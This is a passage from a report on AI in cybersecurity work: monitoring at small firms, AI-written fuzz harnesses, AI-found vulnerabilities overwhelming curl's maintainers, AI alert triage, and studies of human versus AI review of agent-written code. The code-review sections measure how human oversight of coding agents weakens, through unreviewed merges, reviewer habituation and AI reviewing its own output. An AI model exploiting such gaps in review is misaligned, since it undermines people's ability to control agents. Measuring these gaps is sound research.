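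Other safeguards did spread over the same period. Between INE's earlier and later rounds, use of two-factor authentication rose from 22% to 32% of firms with ten or more staff, and from 10% to 14% of the smallest firms. In the UK it rose from 35% to 43% of micro businesses in a single year. So small firms were improving their security, but not by adding monitoring. One plausible reason is that two-factor authentication needs little attention once it is switched on, while a monitor keeps producing alerts. Another is that banks and software suppliers increasingly require it, while hardly anyone requires small firms to monitor their networks.

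Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 93% of EU businesses used at least one security measure in 2024, and that 65% controlled network access, the third most common measure. The least common was biometric login at 18%, according to EU Reporter's *93% of EU businesses apply ICT security measures* (2024), a reprint of a Eurostat notice. Based on these headline figures, the share of businesses with monitoring systems must be between 18% and 65%. The figures cover only firms with at least ten staff, so they leave out the smallest firms, which had the least monitoring in Spain.

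All of these surveys were finished before 2026, so they show which firms had security monitoring before the latest AI monitors arrived. We can't tell from a flat trend up to 2025 whether those monitors have since changed that.

### Contractors and managed detection

Coverage of the smallest UK firms seems to be growing only through outsourcing. The share of micro businesses with an external cyber security provider rose from 39% to 44% in a year, or roughly 58,000 more firms. Each year's sample had just over 1,000 micro businesses, so the true increase could be anywhere from about one to nine percentage points. The share across businesses of all sizes has been broadly stable for several years, which is a reason to wait for another survey before calling this rise a trend.

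A provider may only set up firewalls and repair laptops. The most relevant providers here sell managed detection, in which their analysts and software monitor many clients at once. The provider installs a small program on each client's computers and connects to its email and cloud accounts to collect a continuous stream of records showing who logged in and from where, which programs started, and which outside machines they contacted. Software compares these records with known methods of attack and with the client's normal activity, and discards nearly all of them. An analyst examines the rest. If an attack looks real, the analyst phones the client or, where the contract allows, disconnects the affected computer or locks the account.

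Small firms can't easily run their own security monitoring because attacks come at any hour. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one analyst on duty takes nearly five people working 35 hours each, before holidays. That is half the workforce of a ten-person firm. If a contractor's team of five serves 200 clients and each analyst costs £50,000 a year (both numbers are invented for illustration), the labour costs £1,250 per client per year. Organisations with small teams told the UK survey's interviewers that round-the-clock cover was a major advantage of using a contractor. One medium-sized construction firm said its provider "will generally bring any issues to my attention first".

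When a micro business hires such a service, it nearly always adds oversight rather than replacing a specialist, because it seldom has one. Only 3% of the people in charge of cyber security at micro businesses had an IT job. More often they were the owner, the chief executive or another senior manager. In Spain, 25% of the smallest firms had employees handling their security and 26% used outside providers, so at most about half had anyone handling it. The service still employs analysts, though, and each new client adds to their work.

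Many large firms, by contrast, use both their own staff and outside providers for security. In INE's earlier round, 82% of Spanish firms with 250 or more staff used their own employees and 66% used outside providers, so at least 48% used both. When a firm like that extends its contract, the provider's analysts may take over work its own analysts were doing.

AI can also replace people inside the provider while extending cover to new clients. Suppose a provider has 50 analysts and 2,000 clients, and an AI monitor halves the human work each client needs. The provider could keep its 2,000 clients and employ 25 analysts, or keep its 50 analysts and serve 4,000 clients. It could also serve 3,200 clients with 40 analysts, in which case 1,200 more firms would be monitored and ten analysts would lose their jobs. A survey of clients would record the added clients but not the lost jobs, so measuring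 the effect on jobs requires employment records.

### AI tools and precautions

The 2025/2026 UK survey was the first in the series with a section on AI. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it, a total of 31%. Of these businesses, only 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

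The 24% figure understates how common such practices are among adopters, because it includes firms that are only considering AI and have little reason to have them yet. But even if every firm with practices had already adopted AI, only 35% of adopters would have them. A "practice" may also be as modest as a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot. In the American survey, nearly all firms used AI, but only 46% had formal guidelines on using it.

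Most of these firms may not yet have many agent actions to check, although they seem an obvious place for automated checks on AI. Eurostat found that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025, up from 13% the year before. The share was 55% among large firms and 19% among small and medium ones. The most common uses were analysing text, generating images, video or sound, and generating text or speech. When a firm drafts letters with a chatbot, a person reads each output, at least in principle. Agents that run commands raise a different problem, and the overall figures for AI use don't separate them from chatbots.

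Firms use AI for security less often than for other work. In Spain, 27% of firms that use AI apply it to security, according to INE, as do 21% of AI-using firms with 10 to 49 staff. If Spanish firms adopt AI at about the EU rate, roughly one Spanish firm in twenty uses it for security. Most organisations in the UK survey's 44 in-depth interviews also said they did not use AI for defence. Both results probably miss AI built into ordinary products, since an owner can use an email filter without knowing how it recognises fraudulent messages.

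### Is price the obstacle?

Some of the evidence points to price. A small health and social care business told the UK interviewers that, with the economy as it was, it couldn't just find "18 grand" for new computer systems. In *The use of artificial intelligence technologies in the European Union* (2026), Eurostat suggests that cost, economies of scale, the complexity of the technology and a lack of expertise in smaller firms may all contribute to large firms' greater use of AI.

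The losses that small firms report also make expensive protection hard to justify. About 42% of UK micro businesses noticed a breach or attack in the past year. Among affected micro and small businesses, around 5% put the cost of the most disruptive one at £4,000 or more, and the median cost across all affected businesses was £0. So about 2% of micro businesses a year report a loss of £4,000 or more. If each of them lost £4,000, the average across all micro businesses would be £84, and a monitor that prevented 60% of these losses would save the average firm about £50 a year.

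An owner who reasons this way might buy software for a few pounds a month but would turn down the £1,250 service. Expected losses would have to be about twelve times higher to justify even half that price (£625). The calculation leaves out smaller losses, unnoticed attacks and the rare disaster that closes a business, all of which make protection worth more than £50. The government warns that the survey measures extreme costs poorly. Still, most owners have never experienced such a disaster, and their own experience probably influences what they are willing to pay.

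Other evidence suggests that many firms never compare prices. The survey asked businesses without cyber insurance why they had none. The most common reason was lack of awareness (39%), followed by insurance not being a budget priority (34%) and a lack of interest among the leadership (27%). Only 19% said it was too expensive. These answers are only a rough guide, because they concern insurance rather than monitoring and "not a budget priority" is partly about price. In the same survey, though, 30% of micro businesses called cyber security a low priority, while no large business did. Among businesses that recalled seeing government guidance, 46% did nothing about it.

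Lack of trust is another obstacle that a lower price won't remove. One small administration firm said it would look at an AI security product, but would want the AI to have something like an accountant's qualification before giving it access to the firm's spreadsheets.

The main thing keeping small firms from security monitoring is probably the cost of skilled labor rather than the price of the software. Malware protection reaches 81% of UK businesses, most of them tiny, because it is cheap and mostly handles what it finds without human help. Monitoring needs someone who can tell a real attack from a false alarm and knows how to respond, and that person's time remains expensive. A cheaper AI monitor could reach many more small firms if it blocks attacks without waiting for the owner, or if it lets a contractor's analysts serve more clients at a lower price.

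## Records of security work: automated scanning, alert review and analysts' jobs

CISA, the US cyber security agency, scans the internet-facing computers of utilities and public bodies for free, so price can't be the reason a small water company goes unscanned. Once an organisation signs up, CISA's software probes its internet addresses from outside, identifies the machines and programs that respond, and checks them against lists of known flaws. According to the news site SecurityWeek, the organisation gets a weekly report with recommended fixes. An urgent flaw triggers an alert within 24 hours, and the software then rescans every 12 hours. The scanner can't examine the private network or change anything, so the utility or its contractor has to make every repair.

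By July 2023, only 165 of about 168,000 water and wastewater utilities, or one in a thousand, had taken up the offer, according to WaterISAC, the water industry's body for sharing security information. Government agencies were urging utilities to enrol at the time, so the number has probably grown, and many of the smallest systems may have little equipment online. Still, making the service free was clearly not enough by itself to get most utilities to enrol.

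CISA says that newly enrolled organisations see a significant reduction in vulnerabilities within the first few months. That is plausible but hard to interpret, because a first scan finds flaws that have accumulated for years, and the easy ones are fixed quickly. The utilities that volunteer are also those most willing to act on a report. A comparison with utilities that had applied and were still waiting would be more convincing.

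The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates drinking water, has put more human effort into each utility. WaterWorld's *EPA addresses hundreds of cybersecurity vulnerabilities at U.S. water systems in 2025* (2026) reports that the agency identified vulnerabilities at 277 water systems that year and worked directly with the utilities on fixes such as stronger login checks. CISA's scanner leaves those fixes to the utility, but the EPA can help only as many systems as its staff can handle. CISA's automated scans also depend on government staff and funding, and TechTarget reports that past government shutdowns froze them.

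### AI-written tests in OSS-Fuzz

CISA's scanner looks for catalogued flaws, but fuzzing can find new ones. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random or malformed inputs and records any that make it crash, because a crash often reveals a mistake that an attacker could exploit. Somebody must first write a harness (also called a fuzz target), a short program that passes the fuzzer's data to a particular part of the code. A harness for a library that opens images, for example, might treat the data as an image file and call the function that decodes it. Code that no harness reaches goes untested, however long the fuzzer runs.

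Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run fuzzers on open-source projects for free. By 2023 it covered more than 1,000 projects, but SecurityWeek noted that it still relied heavily on people writing harnesses by hand. That year Google asked a language model to write some. In tinyxml2, a small library, the share of lines tested rose from 38% to 69%. Google (2023) estimated that matching this by hand would have taken at least a day, and doing so for every project several years. Nobody had done that work in the seven years since launch, so most of the new tests probably replaced no human effort.

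The model follows roughly the steps a developer would. It drafts a harness, fixes compilation errors, runs it briefly and corrects obvious mistakes. It then runs the harness for longer and investigates the cause of any crash. By November 2024 this process had extended testing in 272 projects, up from 160 that January, and had reached more than 370,000 lines of code that no harness had run before. Google (2024) reported 26 new vulnerabilities as a result.

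One of them was in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic. The flaw had probably been there for two decades, and Google says the existing human-written harnesses couldn't have found it. Google reported it on September 16, and a fix came out on October 16. A flaw's age helps show what would have happened without the tool. If people had missed one for twenty years, they would most likely have gone on missing it for a while.

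OSS-Fuzz had helped fix 11,000 vulnerabilities in its first eight years, far more than these 26, but the 26 were in projects that had already been through hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing, so the easier flaws were mostly gone. Some were also in code that already had a test. In cJSON, a library for reading a common data format, an AI-written harness found a vulnerability in a function that a human-written harness already exercised. Running a line of code once doesn't show that it works under every setting, so the same new test can raise both coverage and the detection rate.

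AI systems have since found flaws in OpenSSL without relying on OSS-Fuzz. Schneier's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* quotes the security company AISLE, which credits its AI system with finding 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities that received 2025 entries in the public CVE catalogue. OpenSSL is among the most closely examined open-source projects, so AI scanning evidently finds flaws even in code that people have carefully examined for years.

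### When the test is the thing that crashes

A harness can have its own bugs. If a library expects a program to open a file before reading it, and the harness skips that step, the resulting crash is not evidence of a bug in the library. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes a tool whose harnesses produced 15 genuine findings and 43 false crashes, and names false positives as a remaining challenge. Many of the false crashes came from mistakes of this kind. Someone who had to investigate all 58 crashes would spend about three-quarters of the effort on false ones.

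Better filtering can keep most of that work away from the maintainers, the people who look after an open-source project. FuzzingBrain, a research team, requires each harness to have bug-free code, call the library's functions in the expected order, enter through a route that an attacker could use, and test something worth attacking. The team then reproduces each crash twice before reporting it. In two weeks on Chromium, the code base behind the Chrome browser, it filed 30 vulnerabilities and discarded 52 crashes before they reached maintainers. The team reports a false positive rate of under 5%.

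The same team checked 586 harnesses already in use in OSS-Fuzz and submitted 53 corrections, 45 of which maintainers verified or merged. Some projects that appeared to be tested therefore had partly broken tests, much like human review that exists in name only. Repairing one harness exposed an OpenSSL bug that had gone unnoticed for 25 years.

Adding more tests can eventually stop turning up serious bugs. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) ranked possible test harnesses by the apparent danger of the code they tested. In five projects where the top five harnesses had found bugs, the next five in each found no new memory-safety crashes, the kind attackers most want. So even when harnesses cost almost nothing, a given method may find only a limited number of bugs that matter.

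The researchers also tracked what happened to their reports. Some went to projects whose maintainers were working with the researchers or that the study's sponsor had asked for, and the rest went to projects with no such arrangement.

| Outcome of reports | Collaborating projects | Other projects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 16 | 4 |
| Confirmed, not yet fixed | 6 | 3 |
| False positive | 2 | 0 |
| Awaiting a response | 0 | 11 |
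| Total | 24 | 18 |

The tool found about the same number of bugs per project in both groups, but maintainers fixed 67% of the reported bugs in the first and 22% in the second. The numbers are small, and projects that agree to collaborate probably have more active maintainers. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that maintainers are much more likely to fix reported bugs when they are expecting the report.

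Google has responded by sending a patch along with the bug report. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety flaw in a project written in C or C++, an AI agent called CodeMender now looks for the cause and writes a patch, which the system tests in isolation. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that Google's engineers personally review the proposed patches during the trial period, and that Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. This moves some of the human work from unpaid maintainers to Google's staff. If Google later stops reviewing the patches, the maintainers will have to judge them themselves.

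### Reports are outrunning repairs

The largest public record of AI-found flaws comes from Anthropic, which has used its Claude models to search open-source software since late 2025. Coopersmith (2026) shared the company's May count with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated that count in November.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
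|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those five and a half months, the total number of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day and the number patched by about three. Patches take time, and many of the reports were recent, so some of the gap will close. Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered its totals in November after finding that many reports were duplicates, so the growth in reports is slightly understated.

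Findings also wait for review at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. Claude had identified 37,966 candidate flaws by November. Outside security firms, six of which work on the project, had reviewed 6,376 of them (17%) and judged 94% of those to be real. Anthropic sent another 3,225 to maintainers without this review, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unfiltered findings. The company calls independent human review the "rate limiting step" and says it has confirmed many bugs that it lacks the capacity to report.

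In this case cheap checking has created a lot of work for people. Judging by those reviewed, most of the candidate flaws are probably real, but reviewers took the most serious-looking findings first, so the rest may be less likely to be real. Listing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until it is fixed, and may even increase the danger if attackers can find the same flaw with similar tools before then.

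### What happened to curl

curl is a free program and library for transferring data over the internet, and it runs in phones, cars, televisions and most other connected devices. A small team maintains it. For years the project offered a bug bounty, a payment for reporting a genuine security flaw. Language models then made it almost free to write a report that looked convincing, while the maintainers still had to spend hours showing that a claim was false. After a flood of worthless submissions, the project shut the bounty down on February 1, 2026.

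The worthless reports had nearly disappeared by that spring, but the project was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Maintainers confirmed 15% or 16% as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common, and many of the others described ordinary bugs. Almost every report now involved AI in some way.

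Better reports can create more work for a security team than bad ones. Suppose a team gets 100 reports a month, each takes two hours to assess, and 5% are genuine. It spends 200 hours on assessment and has five flaws to fix. If the number of reports doubles and 15% are genuine, assessment takes 400 hours and the team has 30 flaws to fix. Assessment is much more efficient, at about 13 hours per genuine flaw instead of 40, but the team has to spend more time on both assessment and fixes.

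The curl project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a post by its lead developer. Its total for nearly three decades had stood at 188 in May. The project also joined a free Anthropic service that scans important open-source code, and on November 5 it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that its proposed fix would have created the flaw it described.

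91% of the findings identified a real problem, close to the 94% that Anthropic's outside firms confirmed across all projects, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards. Part of the difference is that the firms count a finding as real even if the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, while curl had raised its threshold because reporters kept sending strange combinations of options that no user would try. A detection rate or false alarm rate for these tools is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which standard it uses.

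The maintainers reached a verdict on all 45 findings and had dealt with 30 of the 41 real problems when the post appeared. Some of the proposed patches were nearly right, but most fixes took human effort. The post concludes that if the findings stay this trivial, the project may reconsider taking part.

That would carry a risk. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same scanner reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The attack would be very difficult, but the project rated the flaw "high", a rating it had given only two others since 2021. The team confirmed it within hours, brought its next release forward by two weeks and shipped the fix on October 14. Maintainers can clearly handle the occasional serious flaw, but the hundreds of minor ones around it wear them out.

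curl has coped partly by restricting vulnerability reports. It accepted none in July 2026, and the maintainers used the month to rest and to review changes they had neglected. Since October 26 it has asked people to report minor flaws in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Checking for rare flaws took the maintainers' time away from other work, including reviewing new code, and this kind of displacement would not show up in a count of jobs.

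### How alert review works

Vulnerability scanners look for weaknesses before an attack, while a security operations team, in-house or contracted, works through a queue of alerts about possible attacks in progress. If an employee logs in from an unfamiliar country at three in the morning, an analyst checks the person, the device and what the account did next, and closes the alert if the employee is travelling. When the queue grows too long, teams tend to start with the alerts that look most severe and leave others unread.

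An AI triage system can do the same lookups for every alert, close the ones it classifies as harmless and pass the rest to people. Suppose a team gets 1,000 alerts a day and its analysts have time for 600. Ten of the alerts are real attacks, and the analysts choose well enough that eight of the ten are among the 600. They recognise 90% of the attacks they examine, so they catch 7.2 a day.

Now suppose an AI system examines all 1,000 alerts and passes on 100, including 70 of the 600 that analysts would have read. Closing the other 530 is substitution, because the system replaces a person's review. Examining the 400 that nobody would have opened is expansion. A dashboard showing 1,000 alerts examined and 900 closed automatically would not distinguish the two.

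Whether security improves depends on what share of attacks the system passes on to analysts. If it passes on 80% and analysts recognise 90% of those, the team catches 7.2 a day, as before. The firm is no safer, although coverage has risen from 60% to 100% and analysts read a sixth as many alerts. If the system passes on 95%, the team catches about 8.6. If it passes on 60%, the team catches 5.4, so the firm is less safe than before even though the system examines every alert.

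Anyone measuring a deployment therefore has to record more than the time saved per alert. They also need to know which alerts analysts left unopened before the system was introduced, and to check for attacks among the alerts it closes. Real attacks are so rare that even a large random sample of closed alerts may contain none. Staging harmless attacks, the security equivalent of planting errors, is a quicker way to check, and many firms already do it to test their defences.

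### What employment figures can reveal

Headcount depends on both how much work there is and how much of it AI does. Suppose a rise in attacks, like the one during 2026, gives a team 50% more alerts, while AI reduces the human time per alert by a third. The team needs 1.5 × 2/3 = 1.0 times as many analysts as before. Its headcount stays the same, so AI's effect would not appear in employment figures, even though the team would have needed 50% more analysts without it.

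The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts "information security analysts" as a single occupation, which combines people who read alerts all day with people who design defences and test systems for weaknesses. Triage jobs could therefore shrink while the occupation grows. The bureau's ten-year projections are based on past trends and assumptions about demand, so even a forecast of strong growth would be weak evidence about what AI has already done.

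Entry-level hiring should respond sooner, because reading alerts is a common first job in security. Catalini and colleagues cite a fall in employment among young workers in AI-exposed occupations in general. A similar fall among junior security analysts would be consistent with substitution, but also with tighter budgets or outsourcing. A study could test these explanations by checking whether junior hiring fell further in teams that adopted AI triage than in similar teams that hadn't yet.

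Employers' explanations for job cuts need the same scrutiny. A company under financial pressure may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it more efficient, and one that sells AI security products has an extra reason to do so. The claim is more believable if the jobs cut were in alert triage, the company was already using AI for that work, and the remaining staff didn't take over the work themselves.

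*CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) reports that in September CISA announced an end to several services in which it assessed how well organisations could withstand attacks, including its ransomware reviews, and that a self-service questionnaire is replacing them. The stated reasons were budget cuts and a shrinking workforce, although readers could easily mistake the change for a case of a cheap tool replacing expert reviewers. The questionnaire is also a poor substitute for a visit, since a utility can report only the problems it knows about.

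In the vulnerability programmes, by contrast, AI has raised demand for skilled people. Anthropic pays outside firms to reproduce and grade what its models find, and Google has engineers check patches. Whether that demand creates jobs depends on who benefits from the work and who pays for it. curl's maintainers have asked the companies that use their software to fund more developers. During the July pause, the project kept supporting paying customers, which gave worried companies a reason to sign up, but none did.

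## Who reviews code now: counts from open-source projects

curl's maintainers have written about their workload, but for most open-source projects the main evidence is the record GitHub keeps of each pull request. When someone opens one, GitHub displays the changed lines, and reviewers can comment on a particular line or on the whole change, approve it, or ask for revisions. GitHub logs each step with a time and an account name and labels many automated accounts as bots, so researchers can count who reviewed what across thousands of projects.

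AI code reviewers usually run automatically. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) describes 16 early tools that a project turns on by adding a short configuration file. Opening or updating a pull request triggers the tool, which sends the changed lines to a language model and posts the model's answer as a comment. Of 178 established repositories that had configured a tool, only 112 contained any comments from it.

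The record doesn't show when maintainers read a change carefully and merge it without comment, or when they look briefly and decide that a proper review isn't worth their time. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review AI-written changes depended on factors such as a limited scope, a clear rationale and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. A pull request that lacks these may look unreviewed even though somebody looked at it and decided against a full review. The record can also overstate human review, since people sometimes post AI-written comments from their own accounts.

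### Agent-written and human-written changes in the same projects

Duma and colleagues found no recorded review on 61% of agent-written pull requests in fairly popular projects. To compare agents with humans more fairly, they also looked at just the repositories with pull requests from both in their data, which left 9,616 written by agents and 5,574 written by humans.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
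|---|---|---|
| Had a recorded review | 71.1% | 65.5% |
| Of those reviewed: by AI agents only | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| Of those reviewed: by agents and humans | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| Of those reviewed: by humans only | 8.1% | 25.2% |
| Any human review, as a share of all | 30.1% | 30.8% |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of both human-written and agent-written code. The two differ in the fourth row mainly because an AI reviewer more often took part as well when an agent had written the code, so there is little sign here that people neglect agents' work in particular. AI reviewers may still have displaced people equally from reviewing both kinds of code, which would produce the same table.

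People gave an agent instructions, such as to fix a failed check, in about 26% of their comments on agent-written changes, compared with 1.6% of their comments on human-written changes. Some of these instructions must follow careful reading, because a person has to find a fault before asking an agent to fix it. Others only restart a tool. Duma and colleagues put "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me) in the same category as detailed criticism, so the remaining human comments are not all evaluation either.

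The 71% also depends heavily on which repositories are counted. In the popular projects outside the shared repositories, 26% of about 24,000 agent-written pull requests had a recorded review, and 10% had a human one. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, searched public GitHub projects of every size and found an AI review on 8.8% of 2.83 million agent-written pull requests, compared with 65% in the shared repositories. Their method misses AI tools that leave no recognisable signature, but much of the gap probably comes from small projects that never set up an AI reviewer. Many of those projects may have no human reviewer to replace.

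In about two-thirds of the AI-reviewed cases that Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found, GitHub's Copilot reviewed a change that Copilot had written. Shared blind spots are most likely in this arrangement, although one product can run several models and the public record rarely shows which one wrote or reviewed a change.

### More human review of agents' code

The best evidence on trends comes from *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, which followed 2,860 repositories. The share of repositories that merged all their agent-written pull requests without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

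Part of that fall could have happened simply because agents submitted more work. If each pull request has a 50% chance of going unreviewed, a repository that merges one in a month has a 50% chance of reviewing none, while a repository that merges five has a 3% chance. But people in these repositories also started reviewing more of what agents wrote. The share of individual agent pull requests merged without human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 12%, slightly below the 14% for human-written ones.

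Often, though, the reviewer was the person who had asked the agent for the change. In an average project over the whole period, that person was the only human involved in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, and someone else took part in another 25.4%. For human-written pull requests, the author was the only human involved in 21.5%, and someone else took part in 48%. If we treat the agent as the author, the person who gave it the task counts as an independent reviewer, so 65.5% of agent-written pull requests had independent review, compared with 48% of human-written ones. If we treat the agent as a tool, that person is the author, and the figure for agent-written pull requests falls to 25.4%, about half the human rate.

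Code reviews by the person who set the agent's task deserve substantial, though not full, credit as oversight. That person is well placed to notice that the agent misunderstood the task or did something it shouldn't have, but is less likely to notice that the task was a bad idea. The first kind of mistake matters more for keeping agents under control.

Projects also seem to review riskier changes more often. Among those that merged some agents' work unreviewed, the unreviewed share was 69% for changes to tests, 41% for restructuring existing code and 25% for bug fixes. Choosing what to review by risk makes human review more valuable than the share of changes reviewed suggests, as with the engineer who reads only the actions that touch passwords and payments.

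### Are the reviewers still reading?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests from January to July 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

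Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habit, with people checking less after many uneventful reviews. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But the same pattern would appear if agents had started writing better code, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong will naturally approve the change and leave no comment. All four main agents received updates that year. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by planting faults in the code, because inattentive reviewers would miss more of them.

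Bodkin and colleagues studied a longer period, using 2,135 repositories from AI research projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a human other than its author had formally reviewed it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 46% of the early-2024 level for changes with no detected AI use, and to 36% for changes with detected AI use.

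In the 332 repositories that were active throughout, humans reviewed about 82% of changes without detected AI use, up from about 78%, while comments per thousand lines fell by about half. Both can happen at once because a pull request counts as reviewed even if an overloaded reviewer only skimmed it.

The fall in comments per line also overstates how much less people wrote about each change. In the monthly totals for all the repositories, the average human-reviewed change without detected AI use grew from about 370 lines to 600, while comments per change fell from about 1.45 to 1.10. About two-thirds of the fall in comments per line therefore comes from larger changes, and the rest from fewer comments on each one. Changes with detected AI use averaged about 770 lines and also received about 1.1 comments each.

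Whether this is dangerous depends on what the extra lines are. The counts include software-generated files, which few people would read line by line. AI reviewers may also have taken over the trivial remarks that people used to make. But if the extra code needs as much scrutiny as the old code did, reviewers are probably missing more. A rise in coverage from 78% to 82% makes up for only a 5% relative fall in the detection rate. If the detection rate fell from 60% to 45%, for example, the share of all flaws caught in review would drop from 47% to 37%.

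Human review did become much rarer for the accounts that submit the most changes. Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, most likely with the help of automation. People reviewed roughly half of these accounts' merged changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. In repositories that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% of these accounts' merged changes in June 2026, so much of the fall reflects high-volume work in newer or newly busy projects.

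These accounts also lower the overall share of merged changes with human review, which fell from about 76% to 68% over the study. The number of changes that humans reviewed each month rose from about 12,800 to 34,800, and the number they did not review rose from about 4,000 to 16,000. The study covered more than twice as many active repositories by the end, which explains much of the growth in both numbers. This resembles what He and colleagues found at a software company, where people reviewed more code in total but a smaller share of it.

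### What AI-only review is worth

Agent-written pull requests are less likely to be merged when only AI tools have reviewed them than when only humans have. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, examined 3,109 agent-written pull requests with review comments. Among those with no formal approval or request for changes, maintainers merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from AI tools and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from humans.

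The comparison is weak evidence about the quality of AI review. A maintainer who wants a change is likely to comment on it and then merge it, while a change that interests nobody may get only an automatic comment and be left to expire. Chowdhury and colleagues blame poor AI comments for some failures, because most of the AI-reviewed changes that maintainers rejected had few comments about serious problems. But they didn't examine the comments on merged changes, which may have been just as poor.

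The merge rate also doesn't measure how many faults reviewers find, because better review can lower it. Suppose 30 of 100 pull requests contain a serious fault. The merge rate is at most 70% if a reviewer finds every fault and the maintainers reject those changes, but it could be 100% if the reviewer finds none.

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects. They found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that humans suggested. A suggestion counted as adopted if the project merged code that was closer to the suggestion than to the original.

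However, AI reviewers made far more suggestions, about 88,000 compared with 26,000 from humans. Multiplying by the adoption rates gives roughly 14,600 adopted suggestions from AI and 14,500 from humans. Of these, about 5,500 from AI and 330 from humans were about defects, although human reviewers often point out a bug without writing the fix. AI review therefore led to many changes that developers thought worth making, but they had to consider about six AI suggestions for each one they adopted.

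AI reviewers probably identified real problems more often than the 16.6% figure suggests. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. Almost 29% were wrong, but for another 24%, the developer had fixed the code in a different way. If the 24% held for all rejected suggestions, AI comments would have led to a fix about 37% of the time. That assumption is generous, since at least 85% of the conversations that AI reviewers started got no reply. Humans wrote nearly all the code in those conversations, so the result may not apply to agents' code.

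An adoption rate also doesn't show what share of the faults in the code a reviewer found. Suppose the code contains 100 faults. If a reviewer makes only one suggestion that fixes a single fault, and the developer adopts it, the adoption rate is 100% and the detection rate is 1%. If another reviewer makes 500 suggestions and developers adopt 80 that each fix a different fault, the adoption rate is 16% and the detection rate is 80%. To measure detection rates, researchers need code whose faults they already know.

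AI review seems to speed up decisions. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 1.02 million pull requests in 207 projects. They found that reviews started by AI agents, or involving several of them, often reached a decision faster than human-only reviews, but without better quality. They measured quality by warning signs in the review process rather than by bugs. One warning sign is the same reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests, which is always the case for an AI reviewer that reads everything. This definition partly explains their finding that most kinds of AI involvement carried a higher quality risk.

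### What a snapshot can show about replacement

In the repositories that Duma and colleagues used for their comparison, AI agents were the only recorded reviewers of 41% of agent-written pull requests, and people took part in reviewing 30%. Without AI review, human coverage could have been anywhere from 30%, if nobody would have reviewed that 41%, to 71%, if people would have reviewed all of it. The AI-only reviews would be entirely expansion in the first case and entirely substitution in the second. We can't distinguish these cases, or anything in between, from a count taken at one moment. We also can't tell from it how many of the pull requests exist only because AI review made them easier to handle.

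Trends over time give some evidence that AI reviewers are not replacing people on a large scale, because human review has held steady as AI review has spread. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found fewer than 100 agent-written pull requests reviewed by AI in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third. In the repositories followed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share of human-written changes merged without human review stayed at about 14%, and the share for agent-written changes fell to about the same level. In the AI research projects, people also kept reviewing about 80% of changes without detected AI use.

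In established open-source projects, AI review has probably added more coverage than it has taken away. It may still have replaced some of the effort within each human review, and people might have reviewed more agent-written code if no AI had been available. To find out, researchers would need to track the same projects before and after they adopt an AI reviewer and compare them with similar projects that haven't adopted one. Studies of a large company and of Copilot's reviewer have tried to do this.

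## Before-and-after studies of AI code review

When a tool wasn't assigned at random, researchers usually estimate its effect with difference-in-differences. Suppose maintainers who adopt an AI reviewer go from checking 20 pull requests a month to 26, while similar maintainers without one go from 20 to 24. Subtracting the second group's increase of four from the adopters' increase of six gives an estimated effect of two more pull requests a month.

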